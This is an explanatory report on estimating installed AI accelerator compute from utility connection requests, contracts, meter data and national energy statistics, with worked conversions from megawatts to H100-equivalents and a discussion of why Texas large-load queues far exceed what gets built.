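# Estimating Installed AI Compute from Utility Filings and Official Energy Statistics

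## What electricity records measure and why they bear on AI compute

Installed AI compute is the stock of accelerators in place and powered at a given date, whether busy or idle. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI work, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). A large AI data center can hold tens of thousands of accelerators, and each one needs electricity to run and to stay cool. Records of this electricity include developers' applications for grid connections, their supply contracts and bills, and public agencies' statistics on data centers as a whole. Analysts can use these records to estimate installed compute by working backwards from the power that a site requests or consumes to the number of chips that the power could run.

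Accelerators differ a good deal in speed, so a count of chips can mislead. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centers, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance on 8-bit numbers. This low-precision format is common in AI training. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a chip with twice that peak counts as two H100-equivalents.

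Companies mostly do not disclose how many AI accelerators they own. Those that design their own accelerators rarely publish shipment or deployment figures, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Electricity disclosures are also limited. In a 2024 review of thirteen major AI data center operators, cited by Maksimov in *Information Is Power*, only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data center electricity separately from the rest of the business. Amazon, for instance, could publish one total for its data centers, grocery stores and warehouses.

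Utilities have to know how much power a customer may draw before they can build the lines and substations to deliver it, so they routinely collect that figure, whatever the customer tells the public. Grid planners and energy ministries need it to keep the electricity supply reliable. A newer use is finding undeclared computing sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements to limit advanced AI, five of which include monitoring power consumption for this purpose. The paper notes that Epoch AI had by then traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million accelerators to an owner, which leaves about 4.5 million without a clear one. A power connection also gives a site's location, which the owner's identity alone does not.

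### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. Data center power is usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts; a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates a steady 100 MW with the electricity needs of about 80,000 American households. Energy is power added up over time. A site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is one million MWh.

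Utilities and developers tend to talk in megawatts, while national statistics usually come in terawatt-hours. Getting from one to the other takes a single division. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

192 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 0.0219 TW, or about 21.9 GW

The country's data centers used 192 TWh over the year, an average draw of about 22 GW. Their peak draw was higher, and their connection capacity was well above the average draw. Smith and colleagues put the average use of connection capacity at around 50%, but note that this figure is poorly documented. If it is right, 192 TWh corresponds to roughly 44 GW of grid connections.

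News reports can confuse power with energy. The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) put the "annual energy use" of data centers in 2028 at 74 to 132 gigawatts, which is a unit of power. The underlying projection was 325 to 580 TWh, according to the conference slides *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025). Dividing that by 8,760 hours gives an average demand of 37 to 66 GW, which at 50% utilization corresponds to 74 to 132 GW of capacity. A reader who took the printed numbers for average demand would have overstated consumption by a factor of two.

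### Six figures for one campus

The same confusion arises at single sites, and there it is harder to spot, because every figure is in megawatts. Take an imaginary campus that the local newspaper calls "the 500 MW data center". A few years after the announcement, its figures might look like this:

| Figure | Megawatts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Requested capacity | 500 | The developer's connection request |
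| Contracted capacity | 450 | The signed agreement with the utility |
| Approved connection capacity | 400 | The utility's or grid operator's authorisation |
| Installed IT capacity | 250 | Company disclosures, or estimates from equipment |
| Peak demand | 240 | The highest meter reading of the year |
| Average demand | 200 | The year's metered energy divided by 8,760 hours |

The developer requested 500 MW because it hoped to construct five buildings and wanted a margin. A request commits it to little, which is one reason requests far exceed construction. The contract commits it to more, because utilities increasingly require minimum demand charges, which a customer owes even if it draws less than planned, and collateral in case it fails to pay. Given those terms, the developer signed for 450 MW, to be reached in steps over several years. The grid operator has so far cleared the site to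 draw 400 MW and will allow the rest once a new transmission line is finished.

Unlike these three figures, installed IT capacity depends on chips being in place. It is the most IT power that the equipment now in the buildings can draw, where IT power is the power that goes to servers, storage and networking, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Most of this capacity comes from the servers' rated power, the maximum each server can draw according to its maker. In the example, installed IT capacity is 250 MW because two of the five buildings are still empty.

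Cooling and electrical losses add to the power that IT equipment uses. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility energy divided by the energy used by IT equipment. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the Congressional Research Service gives 2 as typical of a very small data center. For capacity, the relevant measure is peak PUE, or total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It is a little higher than the annual average because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site. At 1.2, the imaginary campus needs 300 MW to run all its equipment at full power.

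The campus never runs at full power. Its highest meter reading of the year was 240 MW, including cooling, because thousands of servers seldom reach their rated power at the same moment. Average demand is below this peak, at 200 MW, or about 1.75 TWh a year. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a forecasting study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues at the consultancy DNV and the Texas grid operator, reports that individual sites seldom reach either their authorised connection level or the capacity given in the press and on company websites.

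Three measures of how "full" the campus is give very different answers. Its load factor, or average demand divided by peak demand, is 83%. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the data center company CloudHQ, describes 80–90% as typical. Average demand is 67% of the 300 MW that the facility could draw, in line with the 60–80% that Epoch AI reports for large AI sites. It is 50% of approved connection capacity, the same as the rough national estimate from Smith and colleagues. These figures are compatible because each divides average demand by a different quantity. People who disagree over whether data centers run at 90% or 50% of capacity are often using different denominators too.

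The word "capacity" has no fixed meaning. Smith and colleagues point out that the industry uses "power capacity" both for the IT load a building can serve and for the grid connection its developer requested. Rosenberg and colleagues use "installed capacity" for IT equipment and cooling together. Including cooling and other overhead makes a substantial difference across a fleet. Epoch AI puts the 96 AI data centers in one version of its database at 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW with that overhead.

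Using the wrong figure can make an estimate of the number of chips too high or too low. An analyst who takes the newspaper's 500 MW for installed IT capacity would credit the campus with twice the equipment it has, while one who uses the 200 MW of average demand would miss a fifth of it. Both comparisons assume that the campus buys all its electricity from the grid. If its owner added gas turbines on the site and ran them at a steady 100 MW, the utility's sales to the campus would fall by half even though the number of servers stayed the same. Utility sales figures do not count this on-site power, which is known as behind-the-meter generation.

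### Who keeps the records

Utilities deliver electricity to customers and meter what they use. They are usually the first to learn of a new data center because the developer has to apply to them for a connection. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections (2026)* notes that the utility AEP requires a load ramp schedule, which sets out how demand will grow after the site opens. Such requirements apply to large loads, customers whose demand is big enough for special treatment, but the cutoff varies. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data center region, sets it at 50 MW for the category that covers data centers, while the Texas grid operator uses 75 MW.

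Grid operators run the high-voltage network across the territory of many utilities and balance supply and demand. They compile the utilities' connection requests, study whether the network can carry the new load, and forecast demand. *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), from the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), reports that by mid-2026 large users had asked to connect more than 438,000 MW, nearly 90% of it for data centers. The most the entire Texas grid has ever supplied at once is 85,508 MW. The 438,000 MW figure is a total of requests and does not measure what has been built.

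State utility commissions regulate what utilities charge, including the special rates that many now offer to data centers. For outsiders, the commissions' most useful records are dockets, the public files of their cases. A utility that wants permission to build a power plant for new data centers has to justify the expense, and its filings can include contracted megawatts and start dates that appear nowhere else, though companies often ask to keep the details confidential.

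Two federal bodies work at the national level. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, grew out of the 1973 oil embargo. Maksimov recounts that the government then found it had no credible figures of its own and had been relying on whatever the energy industry volunteered. Congress set up the agency's forerunner in 1976. The EIA's surveys of data centers are still voluntary pilots, so on this subject the government again relies largely on what the industry volunteers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) produces the most widely cited national estimates of data center electricity for the Department of Energy, after Congress ordered a study in the Energy Act of 2020. The 192 TWh figure comes from LBNL, which modelled it from equipment shipments rather than meter readings. This greatly limits its use as an independent check on chip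 sales.

The records closest to the installed hardware tend to be the hardest to get. Connection totals are public and contracts are partly public, but meter readings from individual sites usually stay with the utility or grid operator. Rosenberg and colleagues could analyse 54 Texas data centers only because ERCOT supplied the data.

### Installed, used and planned compute

Different records also cover different stages of a chip's life. Connection requests and most contracts concern planned compute, meaning accelerators that a company intends to install but may not yet have ordered. The gap between planned and operating capacity is wide. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in July 2025, data centers operating in the ERCOT region had 9.0 GW of installed capacity, while projects under construction or in planning totaled 29.3 GW.

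Meter readings roughly reflect how much compute is in use. Idle servers draw less power than busy ones, but they still draw some (Smith and colleagues assume 20% of rated power for AI servers). The number of chips is therefore hard to infer from energy use, even with perfect data. In their main projection for 2030, Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers will use 649 TWh. Another scenario has the same number of installed servers but assumes that those answering users' requests work harder and draw more power when idle, which raises the total to 782 TWh. An analyst who saw only the electricity figures could mistake the extra 133 TWh for a fifth more equipment.

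Installed compute lies between the two, and no electricity record measures it directly. It includes chips that are idle for lack of work, but not chips that have been sold and are still in transit or waiting for a building with power. Epoch AI assumes that the delay between sale and installation lasts about three months.

Utility records also generally don't separate AI from other computing. Ordinary web servers and cryptocurrency mines draw power from the same grid, under the same tariffs, as AI data centers. Rosenberg and colleagues added up the peak demand of each site in Texas and estimated that mines accounted for about 51% of the state's data center load in 2025. Converting that whole load into accelerators would count many bitcoin-mining machines as AI chips.

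## Converting megawatts into accelerators

To get from megawatts to accelerators, an analyst takes out the power that goes to cooling and electrical losses, divides the rest by what each chip needs, and then adjusts for the speed of the chips. As formulas:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Chips = (IT power × AI share) ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

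Epoch AI uses these formulas, without the AI share term, for its database of AI data centers. It can omit that term because it concentrates on facilities built for AI. A utility's figures cover every kind of computing, so an analyst who starts from them has to include it.

Facility power here means the most that the equipped buildings can draw, cooling included, which was 300 MW for the imaginary campus.

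### The constants

Epoch AI's default values for peak PUE, 1.2 for hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) and 1.4 for everyone else, rest on fairly thin evidence. Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging the Uptime Institute's figure of 1.44 for data centers above 30 MW and the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for AI sites with Nvidia chips. The Uptime figure is an ordinary PUE, and peak PUE should be slightly higher, so 1.4 may be a little low. Other evidence suggests that 1.4 may be too high. For an older dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI took an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023 from the 2024 Berkeley Lab report, compared with 1.43 for all American data centers. A 100 MW facility has 83 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 but only 71 MW at 1.4, which leaves room for a seventh fewer chips.

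Chip power is the chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. Nvidia lists up to 700 W for the H100. Server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to the power of its accelerators alone. The rest of the server's power goes to ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. The ratio is 1.82 for Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server and 1.53 for the newer GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell-generation B200 chips of 1,200 W each.

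IT overhead covers the equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that connect them, storage, and the machines that manage the cluster. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200.

Nvidia publishes enough data to calculate server overhead for its own products. For other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs, Epoch AI guesses that the overhead matches the GB200's and multiplies chip power by 1.74 (1.53 × 1.14). The equivalent multiplier for the H100 is 2.08, so if TPU servers had overhead like the H100's, the formula would overcount TPUs by about 19%.

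Multiplying the GB200's two overheads by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 2.44, so a site of this kind needs 2.44 W for every watt of chip power, and only about 41% of its power can reach the accelerators. The same method can estimate power demand from chip sales. Epoch AI added up the thermal design power of the chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 and multiplied the total by a rounded 2.5. Running all of them at once at full power would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State, though the chips actually use less electricity than this.

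### Filling 100 MW twice

Suppose a hyperscaler's data center has 100 MW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2, and only AI equipment. Its IT power is 83.3 MW.

Fill it first with H100s. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for its DGX H100 server, which holds eight of them. That is 1,275 W per chip, a figure that already combines chip power and server overhead. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1,454 W, so:

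83.3 MW ÷ 1,454 W = about 57,300 H100s

Disclosures by CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, can be used to check the formula's estimate of 1,454 W per chip. In the filing for its 2025 stock-market listing, CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. Epoch AI divided the added 290 MW by the added 197,000 chips, nearly all of them H100s or the similar H200, and got 1,472 W per chip, within about 1% of the formula. This match depends on CoreWeave's megawatts being IT power, which Epoch AI assumes because companies of this type usually report it that way. The assumption looks right, because if the figure included cooling at a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power would be only about 1,050 W per chip, less than Nvidia allows per chip for the server alone.

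Nvidia says a GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kW, or 1,667 W per chip. Multiplying by the 1.14 overhead gives 1,900 W per chip, so the same building would hold about 43,900 chips if it were filled with these racks.

That answer is too high because it combines a rack power of 120 kW with Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14, which goes with a higher rack power of about 132 kW. The server maker HPE gives that higher figure for its version of the same rack, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives about 150 kW. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a blueprint for complete clusters, also allows 150 kW per rack, or 1.2 MW for a block of eight racks with their networking, storage and management equipment. With a rack power of 120 kW, the matching overhead factor is 1.25. Using 1.14 instead overcounts accelerators by about 10%.

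At 150 kW per rack, each chip needs 2,083 W and the building holds 40,000. *High Density Reference Design for AI*, from Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, pairs eight compute racks of 130 kW with eight support racks of 14 kW. That is 2,000 W per chip, which would allow about 41,700 chips in the same building. The documents' figures for the whole cluster are therefore fairly close, even though their figures for a single rack differ.

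For the last step, Nvidia's *DGX GB200* specification lists 360 petaflops of 8-bit performance per rack, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so each chip is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| | All H100 | All GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 83.3 MW | 83.3 MW |
| IT power per chip | 1,454 W | 2,083 W |
| Chips | 57,300 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.5 |
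| H100-equivalents | 57,300 | 101,000 |

The GB200 building has 30% fewer chips but 76% more compute. Facility power alone is therefore not enough to tell which of two 100 MW sites is larger, and the answer depends on whether size is measured in chips or operations per second. The next model, the GB300 NVL72, widens the gap in chip numbers slightly. HPE lists 132 to 140 kW per rack, and Epoch AI allows 2,258 W of IT power per B300 chip, so the building would hold about 36,900 chips.

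Nvidia's specifications can be misread in two ways, either of which can make the result wrong by a factor of two. The first involves sparsity, a technique that speeds up a chip by skipping certain multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline speeds usually assume sparsity, although most work cannot use it. The H100 data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a note that the rate without sparsity is half that. The GB200 specification lists 720 petaflops with sparsity and 360 without. Comparing the GB200's sparse figure with the H100's ordinary figure would turn 2.5 H100-equivalents into 5.

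Product names can also cause miscounts. A "GB200" is strictly a module with two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 rack has 36 modules and 72 chips. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write of 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s, but it still cross-checks each case.

H100-equivalents also compare chips by their rated speeds. Actual speed depends on the job and on factors the measure leaves out, such as memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. Leaving out bandwidth matters little when comparing the B200 with the H100. Nvidia's specifications list 8 terabytes per second for each B200 and 3.35 for the H100, a ratio of 2.4, which is close to the ratio of their 8-bit speeds. H100-equivalents also don't reflect the GB200's 4-bit mode, which runs twice as fast as its 8-bit mode.

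### Dating the chips and finding their owner

Connection agreements and meter readings include dates and sometimes a customer's name, but rarely a chip model. The date is a good first clue to compute per watt, which rises with each chip generation. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity industry's research institute and Epoch AI, assumes that AI hardware will become 33–52% more efficient each year. An analyst who assumes a site's chips are one year newer than they are could therefore overstate its compute by a third to a half.

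A single date may not be enough to infer a site's chip type, because large campuses open in stages over months or years and the chips in older buildings usually stay in service. Analysts should assign a chip type separately to the megawatts added at each stage, rather than counting a site that has grown from 100 MW to 200 MW as 200 MW of the latest model.

The chips' owner matters because the largest companies buy different hardware. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia, while Google and Amazon also install large numbers of their own chips. One Google TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The owner is often not the AI developer that uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. An Amazon data center used only by Anthropic is likely to contain the chips that Amazon buys or designs.

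When the chips at a site are undocumented, Epoch AI infers them from sales. It first uses manufacturers' revenue, reported prices and shipment disclosures to estimate how many of each model they sold in each quarter. It then divides the sales among owners. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and capital spending to help split that half. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. Finally, it assumes that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assigns a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips to a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, and B200s to a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025.

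The analyst has to weight such a mix by power before applying it to megawatts. If a company bought equal numbers of H100s and B200s, the B200s would take about 59% of its IT power because each one needs more. Epoch AI applied this weighting to the capacity CoreWeave added in each quarter of 2025 and estimated that the company had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running on 850 MW by the end of the year. That is about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. As expected for a mixed fleet, this is between the figures for an all-H100 site (690) and an all-GB200 site (1,210).

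The one-quarter lag is a convenient average. Epoch AI found that it fitted CoreWeave in early 2025, but shortened it to 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks, by the end of the year because CoreWeave had become faster at installing chips and had little reason to keep billions of dollars' worth of them in storage. Other chips may take longer because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer. That customer can be a server assembler, so weeks or months may pass before the chips reach a data center and start running. The lag hardly matters in the middle of a chip generation, but at a changeover a few months can determine whether a site gets H100s or the B200s that would give it 76% more compute.

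Electricity records are useful partly because they offer a check on sales figures, and inferring the chip mix from sales weakens that check. The effect is limited because the sales data determine only the proportions of each chip, while the total still comes from the megawatts. But an error in those proportions will appear in both estimates and make them agree more than they should. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. There is also some circularity between Epoch AI's datasets. For example, Epoch AI bases xAI's chip holdings on its analysis of xAI's data centers. Epoch AI says that it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it assigns chips to sites.

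### The AI share

The AI share is the fraction of IT power that goes to accelerators and their supporting equipment. Any error in it causes the same percentage error in the estimated number of accelerators. If half of the 83.3 MW in the worked example went to ordinary cloud servers, the building would hold 28,700 H100s.

At a site built for AI, AI's share of the power is close to 100%. On a general cloud campus, web servers, databases and storage draw from the same connection, and the split may not be apparent from the buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling equipment outside, but Epoch AI notes that it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators.

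The 1.14 IT overhead includes the disks that feed data to an AI cluster, as well as the support racks in Vertiv's design. Disks that hold customers' photos and email are not part of the AI share. Subtracting all storage from the IT power and then dividing by 1.14 would remove the cluster's disks twice.

AI's share of data center power is much lower and much less certain for a whole region. EPRI estimated American AI capacity at about 5 GW in August 2025 and described AI as a small fraction of data center demand. That is about 11% of the roughly 44 GW of grid connections implied by Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures are a year apart and connection capacity exceeds what the buildings can use. The share is also rising fast, so one taken from a study even a year old is likely to be too low. The 96 sites in one version of Epoch AI's database,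 most of them American, had a total facility power of 19.6 GW, nearly four times EPRI's figure.

Cryptocurrency mining can use more power than all other data center computing combined. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that mines made up about 51% of data center load in Texas in 2025, so AI could have accounted for at most about 49%. Mines are fairly easy to identify and subtract, but AI is harder to separate from conventional cloud computing because the same companies run both, often behind the same meter.

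### Rated and measured power

All the wattages so far are manufacturers' ratings, which servers do not reach. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by an eight-H100 server, rated at 10.2 kW, as it ran different workloads at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

| Job | GPU utilization | Median power | Share of rated power |
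|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a language model (Llama2-13b) | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and ordinary processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The server drew at most 8.48 kW in the stress test, which was meant to push it as hard as possible. Its idle power is close to the 20% of rated power that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers.

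The Brookhaven data come from a single server, whereas commercial training spreads over thousands. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these data with public benchmark results from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that had trained models on up to 64 servers at once. The most demanding job averaged 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of rated power, and training GPT-3 on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server. Individual servers briefly reached 8.76 kW, but the averages were lower because chips that share a job regularly stop to wait for each other's results.

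The researchers then tested ways of estimating a training run's energy from its length. Assuming that each server drew its rated power gave an average error of 37%. Counting only the chips' rated power gave 27%. Their own model, in which power rises from the idle level towards a ceiling as the computation per server increases, was off by about 11%.

Rated power is usually the right divisor when a record gives capacity, because engineers tend to size wiring and cooling for the manufacturer's maximum. Measured power, which is lower, is the better choice when the record gives metered demand. Suppose a meter showed the IT equipment in the worked example drawing 83.3 MW. At 7.79 kW per server and the same 1.14 overhead, each H100 would account for 1,110 W, so the reading would imply about 75,000 chips, compared with 57,300 at rated power. Even the higher number assumes that every server is training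 hard. If some are idle, there must be more chips.

Operators can use the same gap between rated and actual power to install more servers. Latif and colleagues' racks had 70 kW of supply for five servers, which left a margin of about 27% of that supply even with all five at rated power. Because the servers drew much less in practice, the researchers concluded that a sixth would fit without reducing that margin. A company that planned its whole data center this way would have 20% more chips than the formula predicts from its capacity.

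Something like this may have happened at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. EPRI reports that the site had at least 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The formula converts 150 MW into 86,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 74,000 at 1.4, the default for a company like xAI. Dense packing would explain part of the difference, and an unusually low PUE could explain more of it.

This evidence covers only H100s and training. Newkirk and colleagues caution that the largest commercial clusters, with tens of thousands of chips, may behave differently, and they did not measure inference, the work of answering users' requests. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers in general average about 70% of rated capacity, which is consistent with Newkirk's results. Utilities face the same uncertainty. One grid planner told the researchers that when a facility claims 100 MW of rated IT load,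 the biggest problem is working out "how much demand is that really?"

### An error budget

Each term in the chain has a plausible range, and multiplying all the low values together, then all the high ones, shows how far the errors could compound. The table does this for 100 MW of facility power, first at a single hyperscaler site known to contain GB200 racks, then in a region for which the analyst has only a total for all data centers.

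| Factor | One known GB200 site | A whole region |
|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 1.3 to 1.1 | 1.4 to 1.2 |
| AI share | 90% to 100% | 10% to 40% |
| H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | 1,210 to 1,260 | 690 to 1,260 |
| Extra chips from dense packing | none to 20% | none to 20% |
| **H100-equivalents from 100 MW** | **84,000 to 137,000** | **4,900 to 50,000** |

For the known site, the PUE range runs from just above Google's reported average to 1.3, which EPRI gives as a typical upper limit for hyperscale AI data centers. Compute per megawatt hardly varies because the GB200 design documents give nearly the same figures. The allowance of up to 10% for other computing is a judgment. For the region, peak PUE lies between Epoch AI's two defaults, and the chips could be anything from all H100s to all GB200s. Many A100s, the generation before the H100, would lower the low end further. The range for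 the AI share is based on Texas, where about half the load is cryptocurrency mining, and assumes that AI makes up between a fifth and four-fifths of the rest. Both fractions are guesses because no public record gives the split.

The high end of the site estimate is 1.6 times the low end. Dense packing contributes most to this range, followed closely by PUE. The regional estimate spans a factor of ten. The AI share accounts for a factor of four, chip mix contributes a factor of 1.8, and PUE and packing contribute factors of about 1.2 each.

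The factors are unlikely to all sit at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them by adding the squares of their logarithms narrows the site estimate to about 15% either side of the middle value and the regional estimate to a little over a factor of two either way. The AI share accounts for about 82% of the remaining variance in the regional estimate. Independence is doubtful for regions, though, because a region with a high AI share has probably grown recently and so has newer chips, which would push both factors up together.

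The site result also depends on knowing which chips are installed. If the analyst could not tell H100s from GB200s, the range would widen to 48,000 to 137,000, and chip type would become the largest source of error. Facility power may also be uncertain. When Epoch AI has to estimate a site's IT power from the outside, it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. That error is wider than the error from any single factor in the table for the known site.

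Better engineering data would improve a regional estimate only slightly. Knowing the exact PUE of every data center in Texas would remove an error of less than 20%. A list of which large customers run AI, which run ordinary cloud services and which mine bitcoin could remove most of a fourfold error.

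## Connection requests and large-load forecasts

The largest figures for data center power usually come from connection requests, which developers file long before they install any chips. ERCOT (2026) reported in its monthly newsletter that, as of April 2026, requests to connect large loads to the Texas grid by 2033 totaled 445.8 GW. Only 5.9 GW of that was operating.

If all the data centers still waiting in that queue, nearly 90% of the total, were built and filled with GB200 racks, they would hold about 160 million accelerators by the previous section's conversion. That is almost eight times the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimated to exist, and far more than chipmakers could supply soon.

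### How a request becomes a forecast

A developer applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines, stating how many megawatts it wants and when. The utility studies whether the network can carry the load, and ERCOT reviews the studies. The developer then signs an agreement, puts up money and meets the remaining technical requirements. Finally, ERCOT approves the site to switch on, and its demand grows over months or years as the operator fills it with equipment.

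In April 2026, most of the Texas queue was at the very start of this process:

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Connection requirements met | 22.0 | 4.9% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Only the last row can include installed compute. Using the regional ranges from the previous section, 5.9 GW corresponds to very roughly 0.3 to 3 million H100-equivalents. This is lower than the 9.0 GW of data center capacity that Rosenberg and colleagues counted in Texas in July 2025, probably because equipment draws less power in practice than it can.

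Requests reach ERCOT's long-term forecast through the utilities, which tell ERCOT what large customers they expect. In 2025, according to ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025), a utility listed a project as a contract if the developer had signed an agreement and made a financial commitment. Otherwise, an officer of the utility could vouch for the project in a letter to ERCOT. ERCOT added both kinds of project to a base forecast driven by housing, population and employment, so a project could raise the official forecast without a signed agreement. ERCOT also added electric vehicles and flexible loads, and subtracted rooftop solar.

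ERCOT used a new forecasting process in 2026, under requirements from the state legislature. In April, it published a preliminary forecast with a peak of 367,790 MW in 2032 (ERCOT, 2026), more than four times the record at the time, 85,508 MW from August 2023. The grid set a new record in July 2026 (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). Much of the forecast growth would have to come by 2029, when the peak is forecast to reach 278,003 MW (ERCOT, *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026).

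This forecast relies heavily on early-stage projects. It is 282 GW above the 2023 record, while requests that had reached ERCOT's review or a later stage, but were not yet operating, totaled 119 GW. Ordinary growth of 3.1% a year, the average rate for Texas electricity use from 2014 to 2024, would add about 27 GW by 2032, and medium loads (25 to 75 MW) could add another 9 GW. The remainder, more than 120 GW, almost certainly came from projects without a study at ERCOT.

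ERCOT described the forecast as a planning snapshot and "not a prediction of what will be built", and its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the company expected less growth than the forecast showed. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the chairman of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, wanted to refine the forecast into "something that's more usable".

### Why requests exceed construction

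Applying for a connection costs a developer little compared with building a data center, and applying late can delay the project by years. Developers therefore have good reason to apply early, in several places, and for plenty of power.

A company that wants one 300 MW campus may not know which utility can connect it first, so it may apply to three and plan to build wherever it gets the earliest date. Its requests then add 900 MW to the three queues, though it will build at most 300 MW. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the Texas queue had reached 474 GW by the summer of 2026, and that experts suspected a substantial part of it was duplicate or speculative.

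Speculative requests come from developers who are not yet able to build. ERCOT and representatives of data center companies agree that many projects in the queue lack financing or a tenant, ABC13 Houston reports. Some developers may not control the land either. Speculative developers can still hope to profit, because a site already in the queue is attractive to a company that needs power quickly.

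Projects that go ahead tend to use much less power than their developers requested. ERCOT found that peak demand at data centers with in-service dates from 2022 to 2024 averaged 49.8% of the request. Developers request extra power to leave room for expansion, since asking for more later can mean joining the queue again.

Planned start dates are also too early. Projects from the same three years ran an average of 180 days late. The true average may be longer, because the final delays of unfinished projects are not yet known.

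These problems affect estimates of future compute differently. A delay moves accelerators to a later year. A duplicate request places them at the wrong site, but the company still installs them at another. If a developer gives up for lack of money or a tenant, that campus never gets any accelerators.

Long queues can also make the problem worse, because they give developers more reason to apply early and widely. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand under study in Texas rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in eleven months. Eighty of the projects under study were each expected to draw more than 1 GW.

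### Why one utility cannot measure duplication

A utility often doesn't know why a developer has withdrawn a connection request. The developer may have run out of money, or it may be building the same campus in another utility's territory.

Suppose three utilities each receive twelve 300 MW connection requests, and four go ahead in each territory. The same twelve developers may have applied to all three utilities and each built one campus, or there may have been 36 separate projects, of which 24 were cancelled. Either way, each utility's records contain twelve requests, four connections and eight withdrawals, but the share of requests that were not duplicates is one-third in the first case and 100% in the second.

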